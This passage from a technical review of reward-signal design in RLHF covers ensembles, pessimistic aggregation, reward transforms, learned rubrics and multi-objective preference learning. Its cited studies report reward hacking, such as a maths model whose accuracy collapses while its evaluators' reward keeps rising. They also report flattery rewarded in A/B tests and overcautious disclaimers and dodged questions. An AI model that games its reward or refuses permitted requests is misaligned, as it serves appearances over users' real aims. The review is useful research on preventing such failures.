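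In the safety test, the same two reward models supplied the rewards and scored the final answers, so the large gain doesn't show that the user was better off. Chen and colleagues list their reliance on the quality of the reward models as a limitation.

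## Can the reward signals themselves be brought closer to the principal's aims?

In the earlier example of three outcomes, Z scores highest on both reward signals, although X is better than Z on both of the principal's aims. Weights, normalisation, gates and a user's dial all leave Z ahead because they keep each signal's ranking of the responses. To get X, the developer has to change the signals or use people's judgments to learn when a high signal is a bad sign.

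*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* describes this obstacle more generally. In its model, a system spends a limited budget on several qualities of its output, and the designer can reward only coarser features, each of which rises with a mixture of those qualities. Some outputs then cannot be obtained with any reward that increases with the features. Suppose a "thoroughness" score rises by 1 for each unit of sound argument and by 2 for each unit of padding. Any reward that increases with this score leads the system to spend its whole budget on padding, so the designer needs a score that distinguishes sound argument from padding.

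### Fitting the combination to overall judgments

Developers can fit the weights to people's judgments by adjusting them until the weighted sums predict which of two responses annotators prefer. Fitted weights can be negative, unlike those a developer would normally pick by hand. Suppose annotators prefer X to both Y and Z. A weight of 1 on Signal 1 and −0.5 on Signal 2 gives X a score of 0.40 and gives Y and Z 0.35 each, so training would now select X.

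This repair is fragile. Signal 2 stands in for something the principal wants, and the new sum rewards the model for lowering it. A response with 0.6 on Signal 1 and 0 on Signal 2 would score 0.60, well above X, even if it was terrible. The fitted weights can be trusted only for responses like those annotators compared.

A gating network that sets the weights based on the prompt, as in ArmoRM, can learn to give a signal more weight on prompts where it is useful and less where it is misleading. But no combination of the signals can separate two responses that have the same score on every signal. Designs that send each prompt to specialised components tend to need more computation, according to *UMM-RM* (2025).

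Overall judgments can also improve the separate scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on both comparisons and attribute ratings, so both kinds of data shape a shared network. They tested it on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, using a 2-billion-parameter policy and a larger gold model to score the responses. With one earlier remedy for reward hacking, the gold score fell during reinforcement learning, and with another it fell under best-of-n sampling. Averaging separate comparison and attribute models did better than either remedy, but under best-of-n it did worse than the comparison model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training did better than all of these. The jointly trained model's overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with its attribute scores, so the ratings seem to help mainly by improving the shared network.

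Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score puts a floor under the average attribute score:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, for example, an overall score of 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.8. The main assumption is that the attributes and the overall preference are positively related. A response could still score very low on correctness if its other scores were high enough. The overall score and the attribute scores also both come from the reward model, so the theorem doesn't establish how well either matches the principal's aims.

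Overall judgments are themselves a proxy, and weights fitted to users' choices in the GPT-4o A/B tests would probably have rewarded flattery even more.

### Adjusting the signals in an outer loop

A reward model normally learns from judgments of responses that already exist. A developer can instead let a model work under a reward signal, ask the principal about the resulting behaviour, and revise the signal. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to update the proxy, except that here a model can learn to make the revisions.

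Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026), in *ARCANE*, train a "manager" model in this way:

1. The manager asks a stakeholder a few questions about a task.
2. It writes a rubric and gives the criteria weights that add up to 1.
3. A second model, the worker, does the task with the rubric in its prompt.
4. The manager's reward is the stakeholder's score for the result, minus a cost for the questions and for checking the criteria.

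The penalty for questions grows slowly. If fifteen hard questions carry a penalty of 1, the first carries 0.25. A variant of GRPO trains the manager, and the worker's parameters never change. When the worker makes several attempts, the manager also uses the rubric to pick the best.

The tests used 219 tasks from GDPVal, a benchmark of professional work that produces files such as spreadsheets and reports. Experts wrote a reference rubric for each task. The manager trained on 175 tasks, and the table shows the average stakeholder score, out of 1, on the other 44.

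| Source of the rubric | One attempt | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Manager trained on examples only | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Manager after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Expert's own rubric | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With one attempt, the gain over no rubric was 0.04, which is small next to a standard deviation of 0.12. With eight attempts, the learned rubrics recovered about 70 per cent of the gain from the expert's rubric. Reinforcement learning itself added less. It improved results on 22 tasks and worsened them on 19, though the average improvement was statistically significant. The rubrics it produced ranked the worker's attempts better than the base model's rubrics did on content and legal work, but worse on operational tasks.

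In these experiments, a language model played the stakeholder in the conversations and the expert's rubric supplied the score, so the "true" aims were already a weighted list of checkable criteria, the same form that the manager learns to write. Real principals may want things that no such list captures, and the results don't show whether the method would work for them. Picking the best of eight attempts is also a weak test of a rubric, and a worker trained on it for thousands of steps might find its gaps. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the manager could learn criteria that merely correlate with what the stakeholder values.

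### Allowing for errors in the signals

A developer who can't remove the errors in a signal can try to keep the model away from responses where the signal is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model may fit its data well and still be unreliable for the unusual responses that optimisation tends to produce. Several reward models trained for the same aim might make errors on different responses, in which case disagreement between them would be a warning of such errors.

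*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways to combine such an ensemble: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus λ times the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Here is how they treat three invented responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five models' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
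| Fools one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Fools all five | 1.5, 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The mean gives a higher score to the response that fools one model than to the sound answer. The two cautious rules correct this, but all three rules give the highest score to the response that fools every model.

In the 2023 experiments, each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. Under best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over a single reward model, and the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger, which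 noticeably reduced its performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They used human preference data to train 25 reward models for each task and model size, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of five separately pretrained models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models did better than ensembles with shared pretraining. On one summarisation task, the summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting model's 90 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent with shared pretraining and 85 per cent for a single reward model.

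Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training on an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty reasonably well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

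Adding more models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.68, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.6. According to studies reviewed in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), using different seeds, or even different models, does not guarantee different errors once a policy optimises against the ensemble.

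*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to solve GSM8K mathematics problems with other models' judgments as its reward. Using several evaluators instead of one smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still rose and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula behind the three combination rules. For a response with uncertain reward r, the pessimistic reward is

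−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. For very large β this becomes the mean, and as β shrinks towards zero it becomes the lowest score. Keeping only the first two terms of its expansion gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

The table's shortened rule can lower a response's reward when one model scores it higher, because the rule penalizes deviations from the mean in either direction. With β = 1, the full formula gives the response that fools one model a reward of 0.72, while the shortened rule gives it 0.22. If the fooled model scored the response 6 instead of 4, the full formula would still give 0.72, but the shortened rule would give −0.82. None of these versions changes the order of the third response and the sound answer.

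Disagreement between annotators is another warning sign that is usually lost when reward models are trained. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives the reward less weight where annotators disagree strongly or where the agent's own value estimates do. This reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in simple simulated environments with artificial annotators. The method assumes that the reward's error is small wherever both kinds of disagreement are small, which is false when everyone makes the same error. Singha did not test the method on language models.

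Caution in one stage of training may also cause problems in a later one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when the model later trained on its own responses. That later stage maximised an ensemble's mean score, and the policy quickly found responses that some members wrongly scored highly. The result therefore isn't evidence against worst-case combination, which the developer could have used in the later stage.

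### Stopping one signal from making up for another

When the signals measure different aims, a developer can stop a high score on one from buying off a low score on another without using a gate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform each signal before adding it:

u = ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))))

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. Adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum measures how likely a response is to be good on every quality at once.

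The first two responses in this table come from the paper. The third is an extreme case of the same kind.

| Response | Chance of being helpful enough | Chance of being harmless enough | Sum of raw scores | Product of chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Uneven | 0.99 | 0.45 | 4.39 | 0.45 |
| Harmful | 0.9999 | 0.10 | 7.01 | 0.10 |

The raw sum gives the first two responses the same score and ranks the harmful one far above both. With the transform, training favours the balanced response over the uneven one by a factor of about 1.8 at β = 1 and nearly 400 at β = 0.1. The harmful response stays below the other two however helpful it is, because the transformed helpfulness score can't exceed zero.

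The transform also reduces the incentive to push one signal to extremes. If a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, the response becomes ten times as likely under the raw score with β = 1, but only 1 per cent more likely under the transformed one. In experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness, the sum of the transformed scores did better than any of nine weightings of the raw scores. When Wang and colleagues trained on each quality separately, transformed rewards also produced fewer needless lists and fewer answers that just told the user to see a professional.

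The results depend heavily on the reference. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using no transform. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used a high score among the starting model's responses to the prompt. When they combined the two, the references set the trade-off in place of the weights, so the developer still had to choose one. The method also assumes that people judge each quality independently. If the same people approved of a response on both counts, the true chance that someone approves of the balanced response on both would be 0.90, but the method would put it at 0.81. The method would also count two nearly identical signals twice.

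Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a similar idea from economics. The Inada conditions describe how people value a good such as bread: each extra slice is worth less than the last, and the first slices are worth a great deal to someone who has none. In their main experiment, they left helpfulness alone and transformed harmlessness h as follows:

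- ln(h + 1) if h is above zero
- 2h if h is zero or below

Suppose one response scores 5 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and another scores 2 and 1. Both raw sums are 3. After the transform, the first response gets 5 − 4 = 1 and the second gets 2 + 0.69 = 2.69. The harmful response would still win with a helpfulness score of 7, which would bring its total to 3. If helpfulness were transformed in the same way, it would need a score of about 327. This method penalizes harm more heavily than the raw sum does but, unlike the log-sigmoid transform, doesn't limit how much harm helpfulness can offset.

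A larger language model then compared a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way with one trained on the plain sum. On harmlessness, the two tied on 55 per cent of prompts, and the transformed version was better on about a third and worse on about a ninth. Helpfulness barely changed. Training on the plain sum also led its model to add pointless disclaimers, such as saying it was not a doctor when a user asked about hot dog toppings.

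The method was sensitive to its settings. When the penalty below zero was not doubled, the model dodged questions and won only 7 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared their method with only one set of fixed weights, so a better weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the gain.

Neither transform would lead training to X instead of Z, because both rise with every signal.

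### Recovering several aims from comparisons

Developers could correct the signals more easily if they could infer the principal's separate aims from comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) shows to what extent this is possible. Ordinary comparisons support only a single overall score, so the paper allows four answers: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in a different way.

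In this model, the annotator has a hidden score for each option on each objective. The chance of each answer depends only on the sum and the spread of the differences between the two options' scores. The sum makes a clear preference more likely, and the spread makes "incomparable" more likely.

Suppose there are three objectives, and the first option differs from the second by (2, −1, −1). These differences sum to 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1.41. Differences of (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the annotator would be equally likely to give any particular answer in either case. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether the first option is worse by 1 on two objectives or by 1.73 on one.

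Drago and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons fully determine only the total score. With two objectives, they also determine the separate scores, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, because rotating the objectives into one another changes neither the sum nor the spread.

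If the learned scores understate the conflict between objectives, any guarantee about the Pareto front is weaker. Maximising the total of the learned scores still always gives a policy that is Pareto-efficient on the true scores. With two objectives, every positive weighting does, but some of the front may be out of reach. For example, if the learned scores understate the conflict by half, putting all the weight on one objective has the same effect as weighting the true scores 0.75 and 0.25, so no more uneven weighting is available.

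With three objectives, only weightings fairly close to equal are safe. Putting all the weight on the first learned objective could be equivalent to putting weights of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) on the principal's true aims. Training would then push the third aim down, and the result could be dominated. According to the theorem, another policy could improve every aim at once by up to a quarter of the range of the most variable aim. With more than three objectives, the safe region shrinks further, and the theorem gives no limit on the loss outside it.

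These results hold for one model of how annotators answer and assume that the developer knows the number of objectives. Developers can avoid the ambiguity by asking annotators about each aim separately, as in Safe RLHF and HelpSteer2. This is more work for annotators and covers only the aims the developer thought to ask about.
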